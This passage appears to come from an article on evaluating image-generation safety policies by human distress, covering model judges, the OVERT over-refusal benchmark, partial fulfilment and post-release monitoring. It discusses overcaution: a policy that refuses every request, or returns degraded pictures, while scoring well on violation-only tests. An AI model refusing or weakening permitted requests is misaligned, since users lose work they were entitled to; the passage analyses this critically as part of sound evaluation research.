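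Only 41 of the participants were 60 or older, so the size of that last difference is uncertain. But a model's predictions about crash survivors or grieving parents could be wrong in the same way, and there is little data to check them against. Developers should be wary of telling a model to "answer as a trauma survivor" and treating the result as evidence.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), three models rated the emotional tone of animated films. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings but matched one another more closely. Ridoy and colleagues similarly found that the models in their study agreed far more with each other than with people about age differences.

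None of these studies predicted intrusive memories or compared a picture with a paragraph about the same scene. For now, models are most useful for preparing a human study. They can find badly matched pairs, discard pictures that are obviously too graphic, and pick a varied sample for people to rate. The judge should be a different model from the one that filters the output. Otherwise the filter will remove the pictures that the judge would score badly, and the policy will look successful regardless of how people feel.

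### Counting refusals and what users gain

A fair evaluation has to include requests that the model should accept. Otherwise, a policy could succeed by refusing every request, which would eliminate distressing pictures. Such a policy would get a perfect score for keeping forbidden pictures from users in OpenAI's test, which contains only prompts meant to cause violations.

*OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark of 4,600 prompts that look risky but are harmless and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. Running both sets through the same policy shows whether a lower rate of forbidden pictures comes from better judgement or from more refusals. But the harmless prompts were generated automatically to trigger refusals, so the refusal rate will probably be higher than in ordinary use. A developer also needs a sample of real requests, collected with users' permission.

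The test should also cover requests that are only partly fulfilled. A teacher who asks for a picture of a wounded soldier and gets an empty trench wasn't refused, but may not be able to use the picture. Participants can say whether the output did what they needed, and people who don't know which policy produced each one can compare the outputs.

Distress alone is also a poor measure of failure when people want to be disturbed. An illustrator may rate a picture of a monster as very upsetting and be delighted with it. The questionnaire should cover whether people regret seeing the picture and whether they would ask for it again, to distinguish those who are upset but satisfied from those who wish the model had warned them.

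The researchers should report these outcomes separately instead of combining them into one score. A developer might learn that, for every 1,000 requests, a policy spares 15 people serious distress, refuses 60 acceptable requests and makes another 100 results less useful (again, invented figures). The developer should state what trade-off it would accept before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the current policy achieves.

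### Monitoring after release

Only a released product reaches enough people to reveal rare reactions. OpenAI monitors its image system during and after use, but mainly to detect and stop violations. A developer could learn about distress by asking a small random sample of adult users whether a picture was more upsetting than they expected, and inviting some of them to answer again a day and a week later.

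Releasing the new policy to a random half of users first allows a proper comparison with the other half during the same weeks. Detecting a fall in the rate of serious distress from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 responses from each half for one medium. Testing whether the benefit differs between pictures and text would take several times more responses. Collecting that many is impractical in a laboratory but feasible for a popular chatbot.

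The people who answer may not be typical. Someone who is very upset might close the app without answering, while someone else might complain because a picture was ugly. The developer should therefore also track how often people stop partway through a session, delete a picture or ask for a milder version, though each can have innocent causes. A rise in any of these after an update is a reason to investigate, even if the rate of policy violations hasn't changed.

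Asking users about distress after every picture would annoy them and might make them more anxious, and their answers are sensitive information about their mental health. Users should be able to decline, and the developer should keep the answers separate from advertising and account records. The survey will also miss anyone who sees the picture in a forwarded message, so the developer should let people without an account report pictures that upset them.
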